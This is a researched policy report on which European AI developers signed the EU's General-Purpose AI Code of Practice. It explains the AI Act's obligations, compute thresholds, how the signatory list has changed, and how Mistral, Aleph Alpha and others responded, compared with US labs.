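# Which European AI developers signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

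## What the Code asks and what signing it means

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and offer them in the European Union. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which began in July 2024. According to the Commission's Q&A on the Code, the drafting involved more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and the member states. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, appointed the experts and keeps the list of signatories.

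Companies sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence (Regulation 2024/1689). The Act imposes duties on every provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. These duties are the same whether or not a provider signs the Code. By signing, a provider chooses how it will prove that it meets them.

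### Who has something to sign

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Companies could dispute whether a model fits this definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a numerical threshold. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, abbreviated FLOP) and if it can generate language, as text (including computer code) or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

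For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with one billion parameters reaches the 10^23 threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A larger model can stay below the threshold if it is trained on less data. One of the Commission's worked examples has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22.

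The threshold is only indicative, so a model can meet it and fall outside the rules, or miss it and still be covered. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech passes both tests but falls outside the rules because it does one narrow job. The Commission also excludes models that only read text aloud, sharpen images or compose songs from a prompt. Models that only play chess or forecast the weather need no exception because they fail the test on outputs.

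This is why the Code does not apply to some European AI companies. A firm that sells only synthetic voices may train large models without being a provider of a general-purpose one. Building a product on someone else's model does not make a firm a provider either. If the firm trains that model further, it becomes a provider only if the further training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, that means more than 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold for a general-purpose model. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present, and where one does, the new provider's documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification. The absence of a well-known European AI company from the list of signatories is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the company has put a general-purpose model on the market.

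The Act applies to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The only extra duty for companies based outside the EU is to appoint a representative in the EU.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act's second, higher tier covers models with systemic risk, its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. Such risk has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier when its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, a hundred times the lower threshold. By the same rule of thumb, training a model of 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about that much compute.

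What counts toward the total computation matters for companies near the threshold. Fine-tuning counts, and so does generating private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards. Failed experiments do not count, nor does training a larger "parent" model that a smaller one learns to imitate, a technique called distillation.

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or will foreseeably cross it, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must prove this, and the Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have already dealt with the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

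### The three chapters

Article 53 of the Act requires all providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to the companies that build on their models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and misuse. The first two chapters of the Code, Transparency and Copyright, address Article 53, and the third, Safety and Security, addresses Article 55. The European Commission's main page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes the third chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers.

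The Transparency chapter is mostly about documentation. According to the official text, as reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), a signatory documents each model when placing it on the market and keeps earlier versions of the documentation for ten years. A standard form covers details such as the model's technical properties, training, energy consumption and intended uses. The signatory also publishes a contact address, and normally has 14 days to reply when a company that builds on the model needs more information. Most of this stays private. The AI Office sees its part of the form only on request, and the Code merely encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the rest.

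The Code's copyright chapter covers how companies collect data. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the main commitments. Signatories agree to use only web crawlers that obey robots.txt, the file that lists what automated visitors may not take from a website. They also agree not to bypass technical barriers, which probably include paywalls, and to exclude piracy sites on an EU list. They must build in safeguards against output that infringes copyright, and give rightsholders a contact point and a way to complain. These steps do not guarantee that the training was lawful. According to the chapter's recitals, following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law, which remains a matter for the courts.

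The Code's chapters do not cover one Article 53 duty, the public summary of training content. Providers must publish this summary using a mandatory template, whether or not they have signed the Code. The summary helps outsiders judge a company's conduct because it is one of the few documents produced under these rules that anyone can look up.

The Safety and Security chapter is by far the most demanding, with ten commitments. A signatory writes a framework that sets out how it identifies systemic risks and which it will accept, then uses it to decide whether to proceed with a model. Before release, it sends the AI Office a report on the model and its risks. It also gives external evaluators access to the model and reports serious incidents after release. Small and mid-sized firms may put less detail in their model reports, and the cybersecurity commitment does not apply to a model less capable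 than one whose parameters anyone can already download.

Some of the chapter's meaning is still open. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, is a legal analysis of only the eighth commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It appeared more than a year after the first companies signed.

Providers of open-source models get a partial exemption. If the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, the parameters are public, and the provider does not charge for the model, then the two documentation duties do not apply, and neither do the measures of the Transparency chapter. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. The Copyright chapter therefore still applies, so Latham & Watkins overstate the exemption when they write that open-source models are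 generally exempt from the Code. Some models commonly called "open" do not qualify, because their licence is limited to research or non-commercial use, or requires a further licence above a certain number of users. Models with systemic risk get no exemption.

### What a signature changes

The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member state representatives, endorsed the Code as adequate on 1 August 2025. Since then, signatories have been able to rely on the Code, and the AI Office focuses its supervision of them on whether they follow it.

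A provider that doesn't sign the Code must show by "other adequate means" that it meets its duties, and must report its measures to the AI Office. The European Commission expects it to explain why those measures suffice, for instance in a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. The AI Office may also send the provider more requests for information and for access to its models for testing, because the office will know less about how the provider works.

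The gap analysis makes the Code a benchmark even for companies that declined to sign it. In September 2025, Latham & Watkins thought the AI Office might, for practical reasons, expect comparable standards from all providers, but that holding non-signatories to the Code itself would undermine its voluntary nature. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from them that the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so this is a practitioner's reading rather than an official position, but it is consistent with the guidelines.

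The Code states in its opening section that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. It is meant as a stopgap until formal European technical standards exist. Companies that follow those standards will have a legal presumption of conformity, which the Code does not give. If the Commission fines a signatory, it may treat the commitments the company has carried out as a mitigating factor. Much of the benefit of signing therefore depends on how the AI Office uses its discretion. The main benefit a signatory can count on is knowing in advance what the supervisor will check.

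Signatories also benefit from a taskforce they have set up to work towards consistent application of the Code. The AI Office, which supervises them, chairs the taskforce, so they can regularly discuss with it what the Code's terms mean.

### The rules for signing

To sign the Code, a person with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, signs a form and emails it to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), providers who sign "signal their intent to adhere". A signature is therefore evidence that a company has undertaken to follow the Code, but not that it has done so.

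According to the European Commission's answers to questions about signing, companies can sign the Code or withdraw from it at any time, so the public list of signatories can change. The Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025, when it planned to publish the first names, but this was not a deadline. It lists only signatories that agree to be named, so a missing name does not prove that a company has not signed, although a signatory would have little reason to hide it. New names can also take a while to appear.

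Providers may leave out chapters, but they then lose the Code's benefit for the duties those chapters cover and must prove compliance another way. The US company xAI, for example, signed only the safety chapter. That chapter is optional for most smaller developers because they neither have nor plan a model with systemic risk. If such a provider does sign it, the Commission expects the provider to specify which of its models the chapter will cover. Apart from a note on xAI, the public list gives only names, so it does not show when companies signed or which of the smaller ones took on the safety commitments voluntarily.

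### When the duties apply

The duties for providers have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission had no power to enforce them, and the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

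Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats everything a provider later builds on the same large pre-training run as the same model, so a version released in 2026 can still have the 2027 deadline if the underlying model was on the market before the 2025 date. A European developer with only older models may therefore have done little so far and still not be in breach.

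These dates did not change when the EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026, despite press talk of a "delay". The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers particular uses of AI. The law firm Steptoe notes that it neither suspends nor defers the obligations for general-purpose models. The European Commission still gave August 2026 and August 2027 as the relevant dates when it updated its questions and answers on 20 July 2026, twelve days after the date of the amending regulation, and the information requests of 24 August show that enforcement began on schedule.

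## Which European developers are on the Commission's list

Nine European AI developers are on the European Commission's public list of signatories. Three are French (Mistral AI, Pleias and LINAGORA), three are Italian (Almawave, Domyn and Fastweb) and two are German (Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs). The ninth, Dweve, appears to be Dutch. Two more signatories, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta, may also be European, but searches for them turned up only the list itself.

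Seven of the nine were on the first list, which had 26 names when Kroet reported on it in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* on 1 August 2025. Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA joined later, and none of the nine has dropped off. The Commission does not publish signature dates, so dating a signature from the list requires comparing stored copies of the page. Copies exist from 4 August 2025, 17 April 2026, 1 August 2026 and 9 September 2026. Any company that signed after the last of these dates is missing from the table.

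| Company | Country | What it builds | First copy with its name | Last copy with its name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | France | Large language models and a platform for AI agents | 4 August 2025 | 9 September 2026 |
| Aleph Alpha | Germany | AI products for businesses and public bodies | 4 August 2025 | 9 September 2026 |
| Pleias | France | Small language models trained on open data | 4 August 2025 | 9 September 2026 |
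| Domyn | Italy | Language models for finance and other regulated industries | 4 August 2025 | 9 September 2026 |
| Almawave | Italy | The Velvet language models | 4 August 2025 | 9 September 2026 |
| Fastweb | Italy | Telecoms services and an Italian language model, MIIA | 4 August 2025 | 9 September 2026 |
| Dweve | Netherlands (probably) | AI models and software | 4 August 2025 | 9 September 2026 |
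| Black Forest Labs | Germany | The Flux image generators | 17 April 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
| LINAGORA | France | Open-source software and the Lucie language model | 17 April 2026 | 9 September 2026 |

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 names: nine European developers, eight US companies, Cohere from Canada, Bria AI from Israel and two that are unidentified. The Commission mentions xAI separately on the same page.

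### What the nine build

Of the European developers on the list, Mistral AI is the most similar to the large US labs. It trains its own language models and sells businesses a platform for building, deploying and governing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps.

Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that Aleph Alpha has shifted from "frontier" models to products for other businesses, and that part of this work is fine-tuning other companies' models. Since fine-tuning seldom makes a company a provider, Aleph Alpha's signature may matter mostly for the models it trained itself.

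Fastweb is a telecoms operator and LINAGORA is an open-source software firm, and each has developed a language model alongside its main business. Black Forest Labs makes image generators, which the Commission's guidelines cover if the training used enough compute. Pleias trains on public-domain and openly licensed text, so it probably has less to do to comply with the Copyright chapter than a company that collects its data from across the web.

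A company on the list may not have a general-purpose model on the market, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) also invites any "potential future provider" to sign. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs have well-known models, but some of the lesser-known companies may have signed without one.

### How the list changed

The European Commission's list had 26 names on 4 August 2025, plus the separate note on xAI. The copy of 17 April 2026 had 28, with the addition of LINAGORA and Black Forest Labs, which had earlier called for a pause of the AI Act. Neither company missed a deadline by joining later. Both had probably signed by early February, since *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter dated 3 February, counted 29 signatories, which fits 28 names plus xAI.

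The other difference between these two copies is that the first lists a signatory called Re-AuditIA and the second lists re-inventa instead. The most likely explanation is a change of name, though the Commission's page does not confirm it. If they are separate organisations, three signatories joined in this period and one left.

The list then shrank. On 1 August 2026 the European Commission listed 21 names, and the September copy has the same 21. Eight had gone:

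- Accexible
- AI Alignment Solutions
- Cyber Institute
- Euc Inovação Portugal
- Humane Technology
- Lawise
- re-inventa
- Virtuo Turing

AI Studio Delta was the only addition.

These changes may have begun before April. The August copy describes the taskforce that the AI Office set up with the signatories in February, but the April copy doesn't mention it, so the text stored in April may already have been out of date. It is safest to say only that the eight names disappeared between early February and 1 August 2026.

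The Commission does not appear to have explained why the eight names are gone. The firms may have withdrawn, which the Code allows at any time. The Commission may have removed them, for instance because they had no general-purpose model and no plans to develop one. They may also still be signatories but no longer agree to be named. The names were gone by the day before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, which would fit equally well with small firms leaving to avoid the supervisor's attention or the AI Office tidying its records before enforcement began. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) summarises the taskforce's meeting two weeks earlier, on 17 July. It covers the monitoring of models after release, copyright measures and plans for future meetings, but mentions no departures.

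None of the eight is a well-known model developer. At least one, Euc Inovação Portugal, appears from its name to be European, and others may be too. So the number of European signatories has probably fallen, although every established European developer that signed remains on the list. The drop in total signatories from 28 to 21 could easily be mistaken for a retreat by the industry.

### European developers that are not listed

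Several of Europe's better-known AI companies appear in none of the four copies. They include Multiverse Computing from Spain, the French developers H Company, LightOn and Kyutai, the British image-model company Stability AI, and ElevenLabs, a voice company with Polish founders. The Swiss public project Apertus is missing too.

These companies' absence from the list does not amount to a refusal to sign. Each may have signed without agreeing to be named, may be complying by other means, or may have no model that the rules cover. Meta, by contrast, criticised the Code and announced that it would not sign it, as Kroet reported.

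ElevenLabs is the clearest example of a company to which the code may not apply. Its main products read text aloud, transcribe speech and compose music, and under the Commission's guidelines these tasks are too narrow to make a model general-purpose.

Multiverse Computing's best-known product compresses existing language models so that they run on cheaper hardware, and H Company has built some of its agent models on top of other developers' models. Either company would count as the provider of a modified model if it added enough training. It could also be a provider by training a large enough model from scratch.

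The other absences are harder to explain this way. Stability AI makes image generators, as does Black Forest Labs, which signed. Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory, has built a model that holds spoken conversations, a broader task than reading a text aloud. LightOn sells document search to businesses but has also trained language models. Whether the Act's duties apply to these three depends on how much compute they used and which models they still offer in the EU.

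ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the Apertus family of language models in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, so size is no obstacle to reaching the 10^23 threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, a model that large reaches it after training on about 240 billion tokens, far fewer than developers normally use. The developers have also presented Apertus as built with the Act's transparency requirements in mind.

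Apertus's developers might be absent from the list for ordinary reasons. The model is open source, so the partial exemption may leave them with fewer duties to show compliance with. They are also public institutions, and could argue that a free release by universities does not count as placing a model on the market, which the Act ties to commercial activity. Switzerland's position outside the EU makes no difference.

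Multiverse Computing is absent from the Commission's list for the general-purpose code, but it has signed the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, which covers the marking and labelling of AI output. A general objection to EU codes is therefore unlikely to explain its absence. Synthesia, a British company that makes video avatars, has also signed the labelling code but not the general-purpose one. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the labelling code by 18 November 2026, far more than for the general-purpose code, partly because organisations that only use generative AI can also sign it.

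H Company, LightOn, Kyutai, Stability AI and ElevenLabs are on neither list. ElevenLabs' absence from the second list is more informative, because the marking duty covers synthetic audio and the company can hardly argue that its products fall outside it. But the second code is also voluntary, and the company may be marking its output without having signed.

Only five of the nine European signatories of the general-purpose code have also signed the labelling code: Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Dweve, Fastweb and Mistral AI. Almawave, Domyn, LINAGORA and Pleias have not. These four willingly signed one code but not the other, which is a good reason not to treat a missing signature as a statement of policy.

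### Which chapters the European companies signed

The list does not show how much of the Code each of the nine companies accepted. Bertuzzi reported on 29 July 2025 that Aleph Alpha had told the AI Office it would sign the Transparency and Copyright chapters but not the Safety and Security chapter. Yet the Commission lists Aleph Alpha without any note, as it would a company that had signed all three.

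Aleph Alpha's *A Signature and a Stance* and Körner's post a year later, *Transparency as One Pillar of Sovereign AI*, both confirm that the company signed, but neither specifies which chapters. Bertuzzi reported what Aleph Alpha intended to do, and it could have changed its mind before signing. If it did not, an unqualified name on the list means only that the company signed the chapters relevant to it.

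That reading would also explain why xAI gets a note. xAI left out two chapters whose duties apply to every provider, whereas a developer that leaves out the safety chapter and has no systemic-risk model has no further compliance to demonstrate. This is an inference, since the Commission has not said how it decides when to add a note.

Evidence that any of the smaller European signatories voluntarily took on the safety commitments would therefore have to come from the companies themselves, for example in a published safety framework. Whether a company signed the safety chapter matters most for Mistral AI, the European signatory most likely to have a model above the systemic-risk threshold.

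The nine signed the July 2025 version of the Code. The European Commission says the AI Office will review the text at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any updated version.

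## What European developers said about the Code

The Commission's list shows which companies signed the Code, but not what they think of it. Aleph Alpha published its reasons for signing. The views of Mistral and Black Forest Labs are harder to interpret, because their chief executives asked the Commission in July 2025 to postpone the duties that the Code covers.

### The two letters asking for a pause

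Two groups of European business leaders each published an open letter about the AI Act in the days before the Code appeared. Their requests were similar.

Start-ups and investors wrote the first letter. Johannes Schildt, who founded the Swedish health company Kry, began drafting it after Sweden's prime minister called for a freeze on enforcing the rules. Sifted published the letter on 30 June in *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025), which reported that close to 30 industry leaders backed it. They included executives from Synthesia and the Swedish software company Lovable. Julia Elf, co-founder of Schildt's new company, told Sifted that large companies would probably cope because they can afford lawyers, while start-ups might leave Europe. None of the supporters named in the press came from the nine European developers on the Commission's list.

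The clock-stop letter followed on 3 July and came mostly from larger companies. The EU AI Champions Initiative, a business coalition led by General Catalyst, organised it. General Catalyst is a US venture capital firm that has invested in Mistral. Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs and Mati Staniszewski of ElevenLabs signed the letter, as did the heads of companies such as Airbus, ASML and Mercedes-Benz. Most signers run businesses that use AI rather than develop general-purpose models.

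The executives asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for general-purpose models, due to take effect in August 2025, and those for high-risk AI systems, due a year later. They complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations", and pointed out that the Code was still unpublished a month before the model duties began. They argued that a pause would give companies time to prepare and the EU time to simplify the rules. They wrote that AI must "of course" be subject to regulation, provided it was simple and practical, and did not ask the EU to abandon the Act.

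Some of the signers' concerns had little to do with developing models. Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) quotes Hugo Weber of the e-commerce software company Mirakl as saying the firm was comfortable with 90% of the Act. One of his remaining objections was that regulators in 27 member states would interpret the law differently. That matters less to a company like Mistral, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU.

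Reports disagree on how many people signed. The Financial Times counted the heads of 44 companies, according to CGTN's *Top European companies urge European Commission to halt AI Act* (2025), while Quinn, in *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*, counted 49 business leaders. The initiative's page now lists 58 names. Six of these represent trade associations or the initiative itself, so the counts may differ partly because some reporters counted only companies. Other people may also have signed after publication. The figure of 110 in some coverage is the number of companies the initiative represents, not the number that signed.

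The Commission refused. It had said in June that it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance were not ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). But its spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered the letter with "There is no stopping the clock", which ActuIA's *Stop the Clock* quotes from Reuters. The Commission argued that the dates were legally binding. On 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations also wrote to oppose any delay, as EDRi's *European Commission must champion the AI Act amidst simplification pressure* (2025) records.

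The 2026 amendment to the AI Act gave the executives part of what they wanted. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems but kept the dates for general-purpose models. Mistral and Black Forest Labs therefore got no extra time as model providers, though many of the other signers' companies may have benefited from the delay.

### Mistral's announcement

Mistral was the first leading developer to say it would sign the Code, most likely on 10 or 11 July, about a week after Mensch signed the clock-stop letter. The Commission published the Code on 10 July, and a press report from that time, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, says Mistral had not responded to a request for comment. By the evening of 11 July, MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025) was describing OpenAI as the second leading company to agree, after Mistral.

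Several searches found no statement from Mistral explaining its decision, so the announcement is known only from press reports. Mistral may have wanted legal certainty, a good relationship with the AI Office or an advantage with customers who care about compliance, but these are guesses.

### Aleph Alpha's reasons

On 29 July, Aleph Alpha announced its decision to sign the Code. By then, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had said they would sign and Meta had refused, according to MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025).

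Aleph Alpha says it helped shape the Code after the AI Office invited it to contribute. It praises three features: transparency, especially towards public authorities and the companies that build on or modify a model; obligations that scale with a provider's size; and enforcement based on dialogue. Aleph Alpha sells to businesses and public bodies, so its customers are likely to want such transparency anyway.

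Aleph Alpha argues that it was already doing much of what the Code requires, citing its model cards (short documents describing a model), detailed documentation and "source-available" code. Anyone can read source-available code, but its licence may restrict how people use it. A model released under such a licence might not qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemption, in which case Aleph Alpha would have to provide the full documentation.

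The statement mentions copyright and "security-by-design" but not systemic risk. This fits Bertuzzi's report that the company planned to leave out the Safety and Security chapter, but does not prove that it did. The statement is promotional and quotes no executive. Its most useful details are that the company, a smaller developer, took part in the drafting and saw the lighter treatment of small companies as a reason to sign.

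Aleph Alpha's name is not on the clock-stop letter. The company took a different position in its statement, arguing that progress comes from engaging with rules rather than resisting them.

### Black Forest Labs and the smaller developers

Black Forest Labs is the clearest case of a late signature: it was not on the Commission's first list but joined later. Rombach signed the clock-stop letter in July 2025. The dates alone do not show that the company opposed the rules and then gave in, since there was no deadline for signing.

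A product release could also explain the timing. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2, a new generation of its image models, in November 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, so a company with only such models had less reason to sign in August 2025 than one about to launch a new model. A statement from the company would be better evidence. The signature does show that Rombach's support for a pause was not a lasting refusal to sign.

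Pleias, LINAGORA, Domyn, Almawave, Fastweb and Dweve do not appear on the clock-stop letter. Two of the associations that signed it, the German AI Association and the European AI Forum, represent AI companies, but an association's signature does not show that any particular member agreed. The letter therefore does not appear to conflict with these six developers' decision to sign the Code. Their signing also does not show that they support the AI Act, since Mistral signed the Code while wanting the law postponed.

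### Whether Mistral contradicted itself

Mistral's chief executive signed the clock-stop letter, which asked for the rules to be delayed. About a week later, Mistral volunteered to follow the Code, which is based on those rules. Meta, by contrast, refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced the decision on 18 July in a post reproduced by Khayat (2026), in *AI Act*, and cited the same letter in support.

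The two steps are nonetheless compatible. A company can call for the law to start later, as signatories of the letter did, and still sign the Code as the simplest way to comply once the law applies. After the Commission refused a pause, the duties would apply to Mistral on 2 August whether or not it signed the Code.

Companies worried about the timetable had a reason to sign. The AI Office promised signatories leniency during the first year, which offered some of the extra time the executives wanted. Before the Code was published, Quinn cited a Euronews report that the Commission was considering a grace period for companies that signed.

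The executives had complained that the Code was not out yet, but its publication may not have removed Mistral's objection. Sifted reported that EU representatives presented a final draft to model providers on 2 July, the day before the letter appeared. If Mistral was at that meeting, Mensch may have known roughly what the Code would require when the letter was published. Mistral's later signature would still not contradict the letter, because the executives had other reasons for wanting a pause.

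The evidence of inconsistency would be stronger if Mistral had said in early July that the Code was unworkable or went beyond the Act, as Meta argued. It would be stronger still if Mistral broke its commitments by releasing a new model without the documentation or copyright policy that the Code requires, or, if it had signed the safety chapter, by releasing a model above the systemic-risk threshold without a safety framework. Continuing to lobby for a simpler law would not be inconsistent, because signatories do not promise to support the AI Act in its current form.

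In December 2025, the *Mistral Transparency Report* from CRFM, a Stanford University centre that studies large AI models, gave Mistral a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires training data. On a help page quoted in the report, Mistral states that it does not communicate about its training datasets. This seems at odds with the Act, which requires a public summary of training content, but it does not establish a breach of the Code, which lets signatories keep most of their documentation private. A missing summary for a newly trained model released after 2 August 2025 would be much stronger evidence of a breach of the Code, and would itself breach the Act.

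Mistral could consistently sign the Code and seek changes to the AI Act, so its signature is weak evidence of enthusiasm for the Act. The company's later statements suggest that it still wants the rules changed. None of this rules out a critic's suspicion that Mistral wanted credit for signing while it worked to weaken the law.

### What Mistral has said since

In spring 2026 Mensch joined the chief executives of Airbus, ASML, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens in an op-ed calling for lighter regulation. Airbus and ASML had also backed the clock-stop letter. According to The Stack, a technology news site, the seven wanted the EU to "reduce and simplify Europe's digital rules" and to replace detailed requirements with "agile guardrails". They also asked for merger rules that would let European companies grow faster. Their concern had widened from the timetable to the style of EU regulation.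 Their preference for broad principles conflicts with much of the Code, which turns fairly general legal duties into specific steps.

Mistral AI's policy paper, *European AI: A playbook to own it*, is more precise about what the company wants. The paper, which cites figures from December 2025, proposes 22 measures, most of them about talent, investment, public procurement and infrastructure. The sixth would simplify EU digital law. Mistral wants new rules to apply only once the relevant standards and guidelines are available, which extends the clock-stop letter's main complaint to new rules in general. It also asks the EU to clarify the documentation requirements and define the systemic-risk thresholds for general-purpose models, and to let developers of these models use regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

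Mistral wants less documentation in some cases, but it also proposes that AI providers with annual revenue above €500 million produce independently verified reports on the environmental impact of their systems to qualify for public contracts. Mistral would add this information to the technical documentation required by Article 53, which the Code's Transparency chapter also addresses. The extra work would fall on large companies, so the proposal fits Mistral's commercial interests as well as its stated environmental aims.

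Mistral argues that Europe's copyright rules are restrictive and leave developers uncertain about what they may use for training. It proposes a levy on the revenue of all commercial providers, including foreign ones, that offer AI models in Europe. The money would go to a fund for new content and the cultural sector. In return, providers would be protected from liability for training on material accessible on the web. Licensing agreements could continue alongside the levy.

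The legal shield Mistral proposes would go well beyond what the Code offers. Rightsholders might reasonably object to losing the ability to sue over training in exchange for a fund that may not pay them directly. But proposing a different law does not break Mistral's existing commitments, which remain binding until the law changes.

Mensch has since criticised US companies that call for regulation, arguing in June 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted rules to stop competitors from catching up, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026). Mistral repeated the charge in September, as calls to slow down and regulate AI grew in the United States, accusing some firms of using the moment to strengthen their market position, according to Boursorama's *Appels à réguler l'IA* (2026). This resembles Elf's argument from June 2025 that large companies can absorb the cost of regulation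 more easily than small ones, but Mensch also attributes a motive to Mistral's competitors.

On 30 September Constantin (2026), in *'A cover for the negligence'*, reported that Mensch had told the broadcaster CNBC that the US safety debate was a cover for rivals' "negligence" and that Mistral would not slow down. Mensch was responding to that debate, not rejecting the Code. The remark could still matter if Mistral signed the Safety and Security chapter and has a model above the threshold, because it may then have to slow down when an assessment finds a risk that is unacceptable under its own framework.

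## How the European signatories compare with the US labs

Mistral signed the Code in July 2025, making the same choice as most of its US rivals, even though Mensch's criticism of them makes the company sound like their opponent on regulation. The table lists the responses of the large US developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha to the Code by date.

| Company | Date in 2025 | Decision | What the company said |
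|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI | 10 or 11 July | Sign | No known explanation; its chief executive had asked for a two-year pause a week earlier |
| OpenAI | 11 July | Sign, if the AI Board approved the text | The Code reinforces its existing safety measures; compliance should be simple for start-ups |
| Meta | 18 July | Refuse | The Code creates legal uncertainty and goes far beyond the AI Act |
| Anthropic | 21 July | Sign | The Code advances transparency and safety; policy must stay flexible |
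| Aleph Alpha | 29 July | Sign | The Code reflects values the company already held |
| Google | 30 July | Sign | The text improved during drafting but could still slow AI in Europe |
| Microsoft | 31 July | Sign | Signing builds trust; the Act would benefit from simplification |
| xAI | 31 July | Sign the safety chapter only | The other chapters harm innovation, and the copyright rules overreach |
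| Amazon | By 1 August | Sign | – |
| IBM | By 1 August | Sign | – |

The date for Amazon and IBM is the date of the Commission's first list, which Kroet reported included both companies. Anthropic's date comes from CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### Timing, reasons and reservations

The European and US companies took similar amounts of time to decide. Mistral and OpenAI announced their decisions within about a day of the Code's publication, while Aleph Alpha took almost as long as Google. Some of the later companies may just have wanted time to study the text. On 18 July, the day Meta refused, Microsoft's president Brad Smith said Microsoft would probably sign but added, "We need to read the documents", according to The Star's *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025).

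Several signatories said they signed because they already did most of what the Code asks, though they had different parts of it in mind. Anthropic wrote that the safety frameworks the Code requires build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities that it first published almost two years earlier. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* cited the company's Preparedness Framework, a similar document from 2023. Aleph Alpha mentioned copyright, which neither US company did, and relied on its documentation rather than on a safety framework.

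OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be on good terms with European governments. In one statement, it described EU member states as among its top markets and launched a European sales campaign, which included bids to join the EU's "AI Gigafactories" data centre programme and offers of partnerships with governments. Mistral and Aleph Alpha also want public-sector customers, so they share this motive.

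Google was the most critical of the companies that accepted the whole Code. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back European AI. Microsoft's complaint was milder. Its European government affairs chief, Nanna-Louise Linde, called the AI Act "a complex regulation that would benefit from simplification" (CIO Dive, 2025), which is close to the view of the executives behind the clock-stop letter.

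xAI and Aleph Alpha appear to have accepted opposite halves of the Code. xAI took only the safety chapter and called the rest "profoundly detrimental to innovation", as Stieffatre reported in *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*. Aleph Alpha, if it kept to the plan that Bertuzzi reported, took everything except the safety chapter.

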